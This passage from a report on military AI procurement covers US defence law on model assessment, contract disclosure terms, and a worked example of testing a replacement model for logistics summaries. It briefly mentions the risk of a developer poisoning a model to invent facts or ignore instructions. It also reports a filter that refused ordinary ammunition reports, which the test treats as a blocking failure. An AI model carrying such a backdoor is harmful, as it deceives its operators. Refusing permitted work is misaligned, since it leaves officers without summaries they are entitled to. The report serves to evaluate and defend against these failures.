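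Twenty-five experienced users can show which model people prefer and which tasks it suits, but they are much less likely to find rare errors. If each had tried 40 prompts, and someone had checked all 1,000 answers without finding a serious mistake, the zero-failure rule would support only the claim that the rate of serious mistakes was below about 0.3%. In September Michael again reported impressions, saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". A contractor quoted by Military Times in March had called Claude the best and said that Grok often answered the same query inconsistently. Both accounts could have been right at the time, since the models changed in between. Unless the department publishes its results, outsiders can't tell whether the replacements make fewer serious errors.

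### What the law and the standard contracts add

Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 three weeks before Hegseth's memo. Section 1533 requires the department to set up a team to oversee AI models and write an assessment framework for developing and buying them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and, according to Lawfare, compliance with ethical principles. The team is due by June 2026 and the framework by June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The department must assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team closes by 2030, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

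The act therefore creates a duty to assess these models, and the Barrier Removal Board can't waive a statute. But a supplier could release several models before the framework is due, and none of these summaries includes a duty to test each new version. Section 1512 separately requires a security policy for AI within 180 days, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

The next year's act could favor faster deployment or closer oversight. A House Armed Services Committee draft has one section titled "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" and another on reporting AI incidents. Negotiators were still working on the final bill in November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

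Contracts can already require some disclosure. In October the department issued standard terms to enforce the administration's policy that language models should be truthful and ideologically neutral. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that under these terms a supplier may have to provide documentation of its model and, for riskier uses, information about training, evaluations and safeguards. The supplier must also answer a written complaint about an output within 15 business days. The White House memo behind the policy lets agencies ask resellers about any system prompts, filters or further training they have added, but The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) points out that the memo doesn't bind national security systems. Because these terms are meant to police bias, a project that wants fixed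 versions and warning of changes should write those into its own contract.

### Evidence a buyer can demand or make

| Evidence | What it helps to show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version, named in the contract | The model in use is the one the buyer tested | That the supplier hasn't changed the filter or hardware behind the same name |
| Notice of changes | When to test again | That the supplier reported every change |
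| A period with old and new versions both available | How they differ on current work | How the new one handles conditions that didn't arise in that period |
| Private tests on the buyer's own task | Accuracy on that task | Accuracy on other tasks, or the absence of a hidden fault |
| Repeated runs | How much the answers vary | Accuracy on cases outside the test |
| The supplier's test records | What the supplier looked for and found | Accuracy on the buyer's reports |
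| Rights to logs, prompts, data and, where possible, weights | That the buyer can investigate a fault or change supplier | That the model is accurate |

Suppliers should give notice of changes to the model, the system prompt, the filter, connected tools and the number format of the weights. To save money, a supplier could move a model to a more compressed format without changing its name. This could reduce the model's accuracy, an effect Kübler and colleagues measured.

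The buyer can also look for changes that nobody announced. It chooses 50 short factual questions that the model answered the same way in each of 20 earlier runs, and asks them again every day. If an unannounced update changes the answers to 5% of such questions, the chance that at least one of the 50 changes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

A changed answer doesn't prove that the supplier altered anything, but it gives the buyer a reason to ask.

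When the supplier hosts the model, running a private test sends the supplier the questions. To keep the test private, the contract should forbid the supplier from storing the questions or training on them, and the buyer should keep the correct answers on its own computers.

No item in the table rules out deliberate sabotage. Michael himself worried in Fortune (2026) that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for instance by training it to invent facts or ignore instructions. As with poisoned training images, ordinary tests could miss the fault. A buyer also cannot claim to know where the training data came from if the supplier withholds it. The safety case therefore has to make a narrower claim, such as that summaries from this version are accurate enough for an officer who checks each critical shortage against the original report.

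### Replacing the model in the logistics tool

Suppose the supplier will withdraw the headquarters' current model and offers a new one. The figures below are invented. The test team has stored reports from 300 evenings, and two logisticians have identified one critical shortage in each evening's reports.

The team freezes those reports and answers, the scoring rules, a copy of the stock database, the filter setting, the length limit and the setting that controls how much the model's wording varies. The system prompt is more difficult because the headquarters wrote it to suit the old model, so the team tests the new model twice, once with the old prompt to isolate the effect of the model and once with a prompt adapted to the new model using data from 100 separate evenings.

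Each model summarises every evening five times, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. If a model omits a particular shortage one time in ten, one run has a 10% chance of revealing the error and five runs have a 41% chance. An evening counts as correct only if all five summaries report the shortage correctly.

| Configuration | Evenings correct, of 300 |
|---|---|
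| Old model, old prompt | 288 |
| New model, old prompt | 276 |
| New model, adapted prompt | 291 |

Testing the new model with only the old prompt would have made it look worse than it is. The release decision depends on the results with the adapted prompt, because officers would use that prompt.

Repeated runs don't replace new evenings. For n evenings with k runs each, the standard error of the average accuracy is

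√((B + W / k) / n)

where B is the variance between evenings and W is the variance between runs of the same evening. With B = 0.0105 and W = 0.0072, one run of 300 evenings gives a standard error of 0.77 percentage points and five runs give 0.63. No number of runs would bring it below 0.59, but five runs of 600 evenings would give 0.45.

**Checking the grader.** The two final configurations produce 3,000 summaries. At three minutes each, a person would need 150 hours to mark them, so the team uses another language model to flag errors. It first tests this grader on 100 summaries with planted errors and 100 that logisticians have confirmed as correct. The grader flags 92 of the faulty ones and three of the correct ones. It then flags 69 of the new model's 1,500 summaries, or 4.6%. The estimated true error rate is

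(0.046 − 0.03) / (0.92 − 0.03) ≈ 0.018

or about 27 summaries. Roughly 44 of the 69 flags are therefore false alarms, and the grader has probably missed about two real errors. People need to read every flagged summary and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which model wrote them.

The grader could also be biased towards one model. If it caught 92% of the old model's errors but only 80% of the new model's, the new model would look better than it was. The team should measure the share of errors the grader catches for each model separately and, where possible, avoid a grader from either model's supplier. It also has to keep the grader's version fixed, as it would for any other scoring program.

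**Deciding on release.** The new model correctly summarizes nine evenings that the old model got wrong, but makes errors on six that the old model got right. Its net gain is one percentage point, with a lower bound of about −1.1, which is within a non-inferiority margin of two points. In four of the six new errors, the model used a figure that a sub-unit had later corrected. Two of those four summaries listed a company's broken-down ambulance as working.

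| Check | Limit | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical shortages overall | Lower bound above −2 points | −1.1 points | Pass |
| Newly missed medical or ambulance shortages | None | 2 | Block |
| Invented shortages | At most 1% of summaries | 0.4% | Pass |
| Refused requests | None | 3, all on ammunition reports | Block |
| Supplier names the exact model and filter versions | Both | Model only | Block |
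| Trial with logistics officers | They catch at least as many planted errors as with the old model | Not yet run | Wait |

The headquarters can't retrain the model. It could add an instruction to use the latest figure, but a short conventional program that removes superseded figures before the model receives them would be better. Engineers can test that program fully, and it will still work when the supplier changes the model again. The team then needs to test the fix on new evenings that contain corrections, because it designed the fix around the four it had already seen. The supplier has to identify the filter version and stop the filter from rejecting ammunition reports, and any change to the filter means running the tests again.

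If the new model had passed first time, the tests would have fitted within 30 days. Generating the summaries takes a few hours, reading the flagged ones takes about a day, and the officers' trial might take two weeks. The program, the fresh evenings and the filter change will probably take another month. If the supplier withdraws the old model on day 30, the headquarters will have to use the new one, which misreports ambulances, or write the summaries by hand. A contract that kept the old model available for 90 days would give the headquarters time to finish.
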